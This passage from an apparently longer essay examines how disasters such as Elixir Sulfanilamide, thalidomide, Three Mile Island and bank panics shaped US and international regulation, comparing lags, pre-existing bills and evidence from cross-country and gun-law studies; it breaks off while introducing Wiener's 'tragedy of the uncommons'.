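The EPA makes more sense as a response to the environmental movement than to the 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill, though the spill is a popular explanation for it. Nixon built the agency mostly out of existing programmes on air and water pollution, pesticides, radiation and solid waste. The Department of the Interior continued to regulate offshore drilling, the activity that had caused the spill. Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, had been a bestseller in 1962, and some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. The spill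 gave the movement more supporters, as did a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Ohio in June 1969. Nixon created the agency through a reorganisation plan, which could take effect without a new statute unless Congress rejected it. The agency gained major new powers over air pollution on December 31, when Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970.

A chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of waste in Love Canal, an old canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and sold the site to the local school board in 1953. A school and houses were then built there. In August 1978, after chemicals had seeped into basements, the state declared a health emergency and began moving families out. Researchers have never agreed on how much illness the waste caused. Congress had passed a hazardous waste law in 1976, but it dealt mainly with current handling and disposal and did little about abandoned dumps.

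The Superfund law of December 1980 filled that gap, 28 months after the state's declaration. It let the EPA clean up a site itself or order the polluters to do so, and courts made companies pay even for dumping that had been legal at the time. Taxes on oil and chemicals supplied most of the original fund.

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. In August 1985 another leak, at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded first with a 1986 law that required companies to tell local officials and residents about the dangerous chemicals they held. It authorised the Chemical Safety Board in November 1990, almost six years after Bhopal and a year after an explosion at a chemical plant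 in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The board did not start work until January 1998, because it had no funding for most of the intervening years.

The Chemical Safety Board can only investigate and recommend, like the National Transportation Safety Board, on which Congress modelled it. But the 1990 law also ordered OSHA and the EPA to write binding rules on preventing chemical accidents. OSHA already existed, and it issued its rule in 1992, six years before the board opened.

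Congress did the same after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 raised the limits on what spillers had to pay, required companies to plan for spills, and began phasing out single-hull tankers. It gave most of the work on tankers to the Coast Guard, which had absorbed the old steamboat inspectors in the 1940s.

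### Banks and markets

In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from several New York trust companies. The US had no central bank, so the financier J. P. Morgan organised a rescue. In May 1908 Congress passed a stopgap law that let groups of banks issue emergency currency. The law also set up a commission to study a permanent remedy. The Federal Reserve Act followed in December 1913, more than six years after the panic. It created a system of regional banks that could issue currency, lend to member banks that were short of cash, and examine their books.

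This slow and careful response did not prevent a much worse crisis. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Many of them did not belong to the Federal Reserve System and could not borrow from it directly. Most economists now think the Fed also did far too little to support the banking system as a whole.

Congress acted faster in the banking crisis of 1933. In March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to stop the withdrawals, and in June he signed the law creating the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). From January 1934 the FDIC insured deposits up to $2,500, and it could examine the insured state banks that the Fed did not supervise. The insurance gave depositors much less reason to join a run. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, partly because the weakest banks had already closed and the economy was recovering.

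The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was a response to a different part of the crisis, the stock market crash of October 1929. Senate hearings in 1933 exposed self-dealing by leading bankers and kept the subject in the news. A May 1933 law required companies to disclose their finances when they sold new shares and put the existing Federal Trade Commission in charge of enforcement. A second law created the SEC in June 1934, with authority over stock exchanges and the power to investigate fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also followed financial scandals or crises.

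### Counting from the first disaster

| Event | Loss | Law or body | Lag | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steamboat explosions, 1838 | Over 300 dead | Act of 1838 | 10 weeks after the *Moselle* | Fee-paid inspections and penalties, with no agency |
| Explosions up to 1852 | Over 700 dead | Act of 1852, supervising inspectors | No single trigger | License, test, order repairs, make rules |
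| *Titanic*, 1912 | Over 1,500 dead | SOLAS, 1914 | 21 months, never in force | Lifeboats, radio watches, certificates |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | As above | Ice patrol | Weeks for the first ships | Warn only |
| Triangle fire, 1911 | 146 dead | New York's factory commission | 97 days | Compel testimony, recommend laws |
| Farmington explosion, 1968 | 78 dead | Coal Act of 1969 | 13 months | Inspect, fine, shut mines |
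| No single event | About 14,000 work deaths a year | OSHA, 1970 | None to measure | Set standards, inspect, propose fines |
| Santa Barbara spill, 1969 | 80,000–100,000 barrels of oil | EPA, 1970 | 22 months | Existing pollution powers, soon extended |
| Love Canal, 1978 | Families displaced, no agreed toll | Superfund, 1980 | 28 months | Clean up sites, make polluters pay |
| Bhopal leak, 1984 | Thousands dead | Chemical Safety Board | 6 years to the law, 13 to opening | Investigate, recommend |
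| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 17 months | Double hulls, spill plans, liability |
| Panic of 1907 | Runs on banks and trusts | Federal Reserve, 1913 | 6 years | Issue currency, lend, examine banks |
| Bank failures, 1930–33 | About 9,000 banks | FDIC, 1933 | 3 months after the bank closures | Insure deposits, examine banks |
| Stock market crash, 1929 | Collapse in share prices | SEC, 1934 | 4 years 7 months | Require disclosure, oversee exchanges |

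The median lag from event to law, treaty or agency is 21 months, excluding the early ice patrol and the two cases without a single trigger. The figure depends heavily on which disaster the lag is measured from. The 1838 steamboat law came ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded but 22 years after the *Washington* did. The 1969 coal law came 13 months after the Farmington mine disaster and 62 years after the one at Monongah. Popular histories tend to name the last disaster before a law, which makes governments look more responsive than they were.

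Congress had already responded to earlier deaths on steamboats and in coal mines with weak laws. Ignorance may be one reason they were weak, since the 1838 steamboat Act contained mistakes that better knowledge of boilers would have prevented. But Mashaw notes that in 1840, 12 years before Congress adopted the better design, a Senate committee recommended many of the 1852 Act's technical provisions and compulsory inspections by competent officers. In coal, the companies' lobbying seems a better explanation than ignorance, because the danger of explosions was obvious. There are exceptions to this pattern of weak early laws. Deposit insurance worked from the start, and New York's factory laws were strict within three years of the fire.

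Some of the strongest agencies came from slow harm and organised campaigns. OSHA and the EPA have the weakest links to any one disaster, yet their responsibilities are far wider than those of the bodies that followed a particular accident. This may be because campaigners wanted protection from a whole class of harms, whereas an investigation into an explosion tends to produce rules about explosions. Two agencies founded in the same month under the same president are weak evidence for a general rule, but the coal law fits a similar pattern. An explosion helped to get it passed, and a campaign about a disease widened what it covered.

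## Whether the disaster causes the law or passes a bill already written

A disaster can cause a law when nothing similar would otherwise have passed for many years, speed up a law that was coming anyway, or change what a law says. One disaster can have more than one of these effects, but each leaves different evidence. If the disaster caused the law, there should have been no serious bill beforehand, or only one that its opponents had already defeated. If it sped the law up, a bill should already have been making progress. Changes to the content are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the earlier drafts with the final text.

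The US Congress passed major drug laws in 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal or a tragedy, and each time reformers had already written a bill.

### 1906: an old bill and some magazine articles

*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) tests three explanations for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The first is that Congress wanted to protect consumers, who could not tell what was in their food or medicine. The second is that producers wanted a law that would hurt their cheaper rivals. The third is that federal officials and journalists stirred up public alarm, the officials to gain powers and the journalists to sell magazines.

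All of these groups had been active for years, and they kept blocking each other. A food bill passed the Senate in 1892, but allies of the cottonseed oil producers, whose oil went into adulterated lard, stopped it in the House. By 1900 no wording could satisfy both rival camps of baking powder makers. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted revealing labels on blended whiskey, but the blenders successfully opposed them. The makers of patent medicines (branded remedies sold directly to the public) opposed any bill that covered their products, as did the newspapers that depended on their advertising.

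In autumn 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, worked closely with Adams and supplied chemical analyses to campaigners. Congress received many petitions. Law and Libecap conclude that the articles broke the deadlock by making opposition riskier for senators.

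To test this, Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes. On March 3, 1903, 32% of the senators in their data voted to take up a very similar bill. On February 21, 1906, 71% voted for the bill that became law. They estimated how each senator's vote depended on the industries and reform groups in his state, allowing for party and ideology.

| Interest in the senator's state | Effect on a yes vote, 1903 | Effect on a yes vote, 1906 |
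|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine makers | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey makers | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey makers | More likely | More likely |
| Doctors | No clear effect | Somewhat more likely |
| Women's temperance movement | No clear effect | More likely |

This is what we would expect if the articles had weakened the opponents and mobilised reformers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1903 vote was procedural and came the day before that Congress ended, so some senators may simply have thought there was no time left. Also, an effect that is statistically significant in one year and not in another has not necessarily changed. Going by the published standard errors, the temperance movement's effect shifted by about 1.6 standard errors and the patent medicine makers' by about 1.4, both below the usual threshold of about two.

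Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat-packers, gets more credit for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 than it deserves. It was published as a book a few days after the Senate passed the bill, although a socialist newspaper had already serialised it. Its direct result was a separate law on meat inspection. The novel may still have helped the bill pass the House, which did not vote until June.

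The 1906 Act falls somewhere between a law that publicity caused and one that it sped up. Bills had failed for about 15 years, which suggests that a law could have taken a long time to pass without the publicity. But the publicity seems to have changed the content very little, since the 1903 bill was so similar. There was also no disaster in the ordinary sense, as Law and Libecap found little support for the claim that processed food was killing people.

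### 1938: five years of drafts and one new clause

The 1906 Act mostly regulated labels and impurities. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded with an amendment that required proof of fraud, which was so hard to obtain that the maker of Banbar, a useless diabetes remedy made from a weed, was acquitted.

In early 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, gave Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, permission to draft a replacement law, according to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, wrote a history of it within months of its passage, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He says there was seldom any reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Even the industries expected one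 and aimed to keep it narrow. The struggle was over how much protection would remain in the final law.

| Date | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|
| June 1933 | Senator Royal Copeland introduces it, without having read all of it |
| January to May 1934 | Copeland offers two revised versions, and the Senate debates one for an hour |
| May 1935 | The Senate passes a new version, after voting 44–29 to limit seizures of mislabelled products |
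| June 1936 | The House passes its own version, then votes 190–70 against letting the FDA police health-related advertising, and the bill dies |
| March 1937 | The Senate passes another version, and the House does nothing for the rest of the year |
| Autumn 1937 | Elixir Sulfanilamide kills more than 100 people |
| March 1938 | A separate law leaves food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission |
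| May 1938 | The Senate passes a separate bill on the safety of new drugs, without debate |
| June 1938 | The House adds a new-drug clause to the main bill and passes it, and Roosevelt signs the final version |

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug against bacterial infections. To sell it as a liquid, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) recounts that the company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance. By September the company had shipped 240 gallons. Akst counts 105 deaths, 34 of them children. Junod counts 107 and estimates that about six gallons caused all the deaths. The FDA assigned most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the case and recovered nearly all of the remaining mixture.

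Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. The company paid a fine of $26,000, the largest ever under the 1906 Act.

The deaths clearly changed what the law said. Cavers calls them directly responsible for the clause on new drugs, which required companies to submit evidence of safety to the government before selling one. None of the main bills of the previous four years had contained anything like it. The drafters had kept the FDA in its existing role of catching offenders after the event, and Cavers thought a general licensing system would have been politically impossible. The disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed the original bill in 1933. The FDA would have had a better legal basis for seizing the bottles, but it would still have seized them only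 after people had started dying.

Even this clause had some history before the deaths. Doctors had been warning about sulfanilamide's possible dangers, and in the summer of 1937 the FDA surveyed its manufacturers and officials then drafted an outline for regulating it, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. The outline did not extend to all new drugs, as the clause did. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* attributes that wider principle to the official report on the deaths, which Congress had requested. The report presented the deaths as avoidable and reproduced a bereaved mother's letter and a photograph of her child.

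It is harder to say whether the deaths got the whole bill passed, and the FDA's own publications differ. The agency's online history says that public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), an article in the agency's magazine, says that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the law.

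In the standard form of the outcry argument, a dramatic event shows the public what can go wrong in an unregulated market, and the resulting outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin quote this argument in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, which draws on the records of the FDA, congressional committees and the American Medical Association, and on Copeland's papers.

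Cavers's account fits this mechanism badly. People heard about the deaths, but few knew there was a bill. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on the front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blames newspapers' fear of losing advertising, and also Roosevelt, who sent Congress only one message about the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask how the bill was progressing.

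The pressure probably came less from the general public than from people who already knew about both the deaths and the bill, such as FDA officials, the women's organisations that had campaigned for it, and a few members of Congress. Carpenter's later book on the agency seems to support this. According to Reason's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the book documents how FDA officials worked to exploit opportunities to expand their influence. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, however, Carpenter said that the disaster did more than anything else to bring about approval before sale. His claim is only about that new clause, and leaves open whether the rest of the Act would have passed without the disaster.

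The end of a dispute over advertising may explain the timing instead. The 1936 bill failed because the two chambers could not agree on which agency should police advertising. Congress settled that question with a separate law in March 1938, three months before the main bill passed. With the biggest obstacle gone, the House might have acted that year or the next even if nobody had drunk the elixir.

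The deaths did not silence the bill's opponents either. Apple growers worried that the government would set strict limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. In the spring of 1938 they persuaded a House committee to add a provision making such limits much easier to challenge in court. The secretary of agriculture said keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting the provision, but the House passed it anyway. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened it. Junod adds a story about the bill's last weeks from the papers of Ruth Lamb, an FDA official. A rumour that Shirley Temple might play a child victim in a film about the elixir infuriated one of the last senators holding out. Lamb hinted that someone had invented the film to pressure the Senate.

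The evidence that the deaths changed the Act's content is therefore strong, and the evidence that they sped up its passage is moderate. They may have brought it forward by a year or two, though nobody can know. Little evidence suggests that they caused the Act as a whole, since both chambers had already passed versions of it. Cavers had helped write the bill and may have been inclined to think it would have passed anyway, but the voting record also suggests this.

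### 1962: a price bill becomes a drug-testing law

The 1962 amendments grew out of concern about the price of medicines. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of an anti-inflammatory drug, describes how the high cost of new drugs after the Second World War led legislators to ask whether governments should judge the drugs' worth. In December 1959, a Senate subcommittee under Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to show that new drugs worked. The 1938 Act required only evidence of safety.

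In June 1962 Kefauver's opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee, with help from the Kennedy administration, removed the patent provisions from his drug bill and weakened much of the rest. Then on July 15 the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Thalidomide was a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The Senate passed a strengthened bill 78 to 0 in August, and Kennedy signed the final law on October 10.

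Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market with powers that Congress created in 1938. A company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, and Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the period. But the law gave the FDA little control over drug trials, and the company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients while its application was pending.

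| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory licensing of patents, to lower prices | Dropped before the thalidomide news, and never restored |
| Proof that a drug works | In Kefauver's bill from the start, and became law |
| Patients' consent to experimental drugs, with exceptions | Added after the thalidomide news |

The 1962 law's most important new requirement, that drugs be shown to be effective, had almost nothing to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked quite well as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness alone would not have stopped it. The requirement passed because it was already in a bill about medicines when medicines became front-page news. Asterisk is right that Congress expanded the FDA's powers in both 1938 and 1962 after well-publicised tragedies, but the main new power addressed the tragedy only in 1938. A disaster may help to pass provisions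 that would not have prevented it, which is one reason to look closely at bills already waiting in Congress, including those on AI.

This effect did not extend to the price provisions, which had been the subject of the hearings, because a scandal over birth defects gave senators no new reason to support them. The case that the disaster sped up passage is stronger here than in 1938, because Kefauver's bill was in much worse shape just before the thalidomide news than Copeland's had been before its disaster. Thalidomide probably rescued the stronger version of the bill. It also led to new protections for patients in drug trials.

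Britain is a better example of a disaster causing a new institution. Thalidomide had been on sale there, and *Phenylbutazone* credits the disaster with the creation of the Committee on the Safety of Drugs and its "yellow card" system for doctors to report side effects. The committee started work in 1964 without legal powers and relied on companies to cooperate. Britain did not require licences for medicines in general until the Medicines Act of 1968. The US Congress could act within three months of the news because it already had a regulator and a bill.

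### The disasters that led to nothing

Birkland's complaint about researchers who work back from a policy change to a disaster applies to all of these cases. If 100 disasters occur and ten lead to new laws, a researcher who starts from those ten laws will find a disaster behind every one, even though the other 90 disasters led to none. To find out whether disasters make laws more likely, researchers also have to count the disasters with no law after them and the laws with no disaster before them.

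A mass poisoning in the United States in 1930 did not change public policy. During Prohibition, thousands of people lost some of the use of their legs after drinking "jake", an alcoholic ginger extract that its makers had adulterated with a toxic chemical. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that an association of victims claimed 30,000 members. Two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation, and one of them later began a two-year prison term. The victims asked for federal compensation and got none.

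Jake injured far more people than Elixir Sulfanilamide, only seven years earlier and under the same weak law. One difference was sympathy. Jake left drinkers with a recognisable limp, which their neighbours and even some of the victims thought they had brought on themselves. Children who had taken medicine for a sore throat were much harder to blame. Timing may have mattered just as much, since Congress had no drug bill to pass in 1930. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

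The elixir's solvent has also continued to kill people. *Diethylene glycol*, a review of its use in medicines, lists mass poisonings in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998. In 2022, cough syrups containing it and a related chemical killed more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. Some of these poisonings led to investigations and tighter rules, but a list of disasters behind famous drug laws would probably include only the 1937 poisoning.

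Many laws also pass without a disaster. *History of Federal Regulation* lists 19 major US laws on drugs, medical devices and related products between 1902 and 1992. At least five followed well-known deaths or injuries: the 1938 and 1962 laws and those on vaccines and serums (1902), medical devices (1976) and infant formula (1980). No disaster prompted the 1983 and 1984 laws that encouraged treatments for rare diseases and cheaper generic drugs. The count is rough because some of the other laws followed food scares that are hard to classify, but it suggests that disasters account for a large minority of the important laws in this field, including those of 1938 and 1962, which gave the FDA its main powers over medicines.

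### A test across 85 countries

A proper test would start from the disasters and look at what governments did next. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They examined whether countries that suffered more or worse natural hazard events, including floods, storms, earthquakes and epidemics, then improved their policies for reducing disaster risk.

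The researchers measured policy using the Hyogo Framework, a UN-backed plan that governments adopted in 2005. Countries graded their own progress on 22 activities in five areas, such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). For each area, the researchers subtracted a country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. They used the mean of the five differences as the country's policy change.

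The study measured hazards in 2007–2011 by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. It divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, so a result above 1 meant a worse period than usual. The study's 10,976 events went back to 1970, but those before 2007 were used only to calculate the averages.

About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the average gain was small, between 0.15 and 0.25 points depending on the area. The correlation between hazards and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, and it remained so when the researchers changed the baseline from 10 years to as many as 40 and when they adjusted for national income, starting scores and hazard type.

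Countries varied widely. Chile's economic losses were 5.47 times its 30-year average, and its policy score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the study. Japan's losses were 3.40 times its average, mainly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that also caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, but its score did not change.

The Japanese result also shows a serious weakness in the measure. In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety regulator with a more independent one, a clear case of a crisis-driven institution. The change did not show up in the scores because they covered general disaster policy. Officials also scored their own countries, with no outside verification, and might have marked them down after a disaster exposed weaknesses, just as the countries were beginning to fix them.

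The study's design limits what it can show in other ways:

- All 85 countries had at least one recorded event in 2007–2011, so the study compares more harm with less harm and cannot compare disasters with no disasters.
- Averaging over four years dilutes the effect of a single shocking event, which is what theories of focusing events are about.
- Eight years of scores may be too short to catch slow reforms, and they leave out anything a country did before 2007.
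- Natural hazards differ from new technologies. A government can ban a medicine but not an earthquake, and an earthquake has no manufacturer to blame or to lobby against new rules.

Even so, this is much better evidence than a list of famous laws, and it counts against the idea that enough suffering will produce reform on its own. It is weaker evidence on whether disasters speed up reforms already on the way, because the scores do not record which countries had a plan ready. The history of American drug law suggests that having a plan ready matters a great deal, as Kingdon's theory would predict. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar disasters in places with and without a bill already written.

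## Why the response does not match the size of the disaster

Across the 85 countries in the natural hazards study, those that suffered more did not tend to have better policy. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is probably the clearest example of the same mismatch in an individual disaster. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open while the control room's instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency water, and the core partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra radiation dose for the roughly 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. There were no deaths or injuries. Yet NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*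 ranks the accident above every other event in history for its impact on nuclear regulation.

Death tolls are an equally poor guide to what governments did after other nuclear accidents and recent epidemics:

| Event | Deaths | Main response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Much stricter US oversight of reactors | Began the same year |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, later cancers disputed | Two binding conventions | 5 months |
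| SARS, 2003 | Under 800 | Stronger binding health regulations | 2 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None from acute radiation, over 2,000 linked to the evacuation | Voluntary action plan | 6 months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Over 7 million reported | Pandemic Agreement without enforcement powers | 5 years |

Three Mile Island did not lead to a new agency, because the NRC already licensed and inspected every commercial reactor. The NRC tightened operator training and equipment standards, made plants report significant events immediately, and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. The resident inspector programme had already begun in 1977. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979.

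Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions quickly, but the conventions are narrow. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation abroad, and the other covers how countries ask for and provide help. Neither deals with how to build or run a reactor safely, and governments did not agree on a treaty about that until 1994.

Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents at the top level of the international nuclear accident scale. Countries negotiated the Chernobyl conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The IAEA also moved quickly after Fukushima, but its members agreed only to a voluntary plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding rule for both existing and new reactors. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force.

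The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. It will bind the countries that ratify it, but the WHO cannot enforce it, and the text bars the WHO from ordering lockdowns or vaccine mandates. The United States left the negotiations before they ended. Delegates postponed the most disputed part, a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed by studying them. Countries must adopt an annex on that system before they can sign the agreement, which will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

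### Competing news

On March 31, 1979, American television networks gave more time to their top three stories than on any other day that year, and the main story was Three Mile Island. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg devised a measure of this time, called news pressure, to test whether coverage itself changes what a government does.

Severe disasters get both more coverage and more help, so coverage and help would rise together even if coverage had no effect. The economists therefore needed something that changed the coverage of a disaster but was unrelated to its severity. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and the amount of other big news in the 40 days after the disaster. They examined whether the US government sent relief after 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. It sent relief after 19% of them, and the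 networks covered only about 10%.

When the networks spent an extra 2.4 minutes on their top three stories, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of US relief by about 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, and one at the busiest time for news had to kill nearly six times as many as one at the quietest. For example, a storm in India killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news, and the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days after the networks covered it. Another storm in India killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta, and received neither coverage nor US relief.

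News coverage probably raised the average disaster's chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points, because the biggest disasters would have received help anyway and many of the smallest would not have received it even with coverage. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, the estimated effect was about 70 points, but this estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be as low as 20.

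News coverage depended heavily on a disaster's type and location. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one, and that a disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a comparable skew by type in 135 million articles from 123 countries, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires getting more foreign coverage than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. They also found that coverage rose strongly with the number of deaths.

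All of this evidence concerns news coverage and emergency relief, and relief can be approved much faster than a new law. An ambassador could release up to $25,000 just by declaring a disaster. A bill takes months or years, so a two-week sporting event seems unlikely to determine whether it passes. Regulation probably depends more on whether a disaster stays in the news, or returns to it when investigators report or a similar accident happens.

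### What an accident reveals about the next one

Competing news does not explain why a reactor accident with no victims became the biggest story of its year, but the psychologist Paul Slovic offered an answer in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He argued that people judge an accident partly by what it seems to reveal about future harm, which he called its signal value. A train crash can kill many people without much public alarm because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. In surveys, people saw the strongest signals in accidents with technologies they dreaded and considered poorly understood.

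Three Mile Island is a good example. The operators misread the state of the reactor, officials gave conflicting accounts, and around 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

The alarm was partly rational. The accident showed that a stuck valve and a misleading instrument could melt a reactor core, which mattered to anyone living near a similar plant. If safety rules are meant to prevent future harm, it makes sense for the response to depend on what an accident reveals as well as on how many people it killed. Measuring disasters this way removes part of the apparent mismatch.

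By the same logic, the second or third accident of the same kind should produce a smaller response. By 2011 people already knew that a reactor could melt down, which may help explain the mild international response to Fukushima. But Germany's parliament voted within four months to close every reactor in the country by 2022. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the same accident had a much larger effect there than in countries without such a movement or law.

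### Victims people can picture and someone to blame

Many accounts of public sympathy rest on the "identifiable victim effect", the idea that people care more about one person with a name and a face than about a statistic. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl as to millions of hungry people described with statistics. A larger replication in 2023 found no such effect, so the laboratory evidence is weaker than its fame suggests.

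There is better evidence that the response depends on who the victims are. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used a national survey that was under way when several American mass shootings happened. Support for stricter gun permits generally rose only among Democrats after a mass shooting, but school shootings raised it among Republicans too. This matches the history of Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose child victims nobody could blame. Wide sympathy does not guarantee a law, though, since Congress has done little after most school shootings.

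Sympathy for victims also leads to a response only when there is a culprit, or at least a cause that officials can act on. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. Once scientists had traced the radiation to a Soviet reactor, nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and the argument between the United States and China over a possible laboratory leak made technical cooperation much harder.

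### Borders and treaty drafters

Cross-border harm is nearly a requirement for a treaty. Many governments took an interest in Three Mile Island, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but hardly any radiation had left the site and the United States could fix the failings alone. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe and exposed an obvious gap in international law, since no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Closing that gap required very little of other governments.

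COVID-19 harmed every country and still produced a weak agreement, so shared harm is not enough to produce a strong one. A pandemic also divides countries over who gets what. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and the same conflict continues in the dispute over who benefits when countries share pathogens.

The IAEA was able to produce two treaties in the five months after Chernobyl because it already had nuclear experts, lawyers and members from both sides of the Cold War. It also had voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents, which it had published in 1984 and 1985 after Three Mile Island. That accident had led to no treaty of its own, but the new treaties turned much of the guidelines into law. When SARS broke out, the WHO had likewise been revising its health regulations since 1995.

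How much a standing body helps is less clear when governments' interests conflict. The WHO had expertise and nearly universal membership when COVID-19 began. By contrast, governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning landmines in about 14 months without relying on an established UN forum. An existing body saves time when governments broadly want the same thing, but it can do little about conflicts of interest.

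### Opponents, and who holds power

The best evidence on political opposition comes from American gun laws. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin examined more than 20,000 state firearm bills from 1989 to 2014. They compared states after a mass shooting with other states at the same time.

A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% over the following year. Per death, mass shootings had dozens of times the effect on the number of bills that ordinary gun homicides had, though ordinary gun homicides kill far more people. But the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of new laws *loosening* gun restrictions roughly doubled. There was no statistically significant change in the laws passed under Democrats, although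 the effect could have been too small to detect in the data.

A disaster may not produce the reform people expect, because political parties interpret the same deaths using explanations they already had. After gun deaths, a party that blames the number of guns will want to restrict them, while one that blames the victims' lack of weapons will want to let more people carry guns. The disaster gives an opening to whichever party is in power, which may use it to do the opposite of what most outsiders expect.

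### The tragedy of the uncommons

All these explanations assume that a disaster has happened and that people have survived to respond. The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2005) considered the harder case in a review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*. In the "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery by each taking too much. But shortages develop gradually and prices rise, so societies often notice in time and create rules. In what Wiener called the "tragedy of the uncommons", a sudden catastrophe may give no such signal and leave little chance to respond.

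CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a Cambridge research centre's summary of a later lecture by Wiener, defines the problem as the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. Wiener gives three reasons for it:

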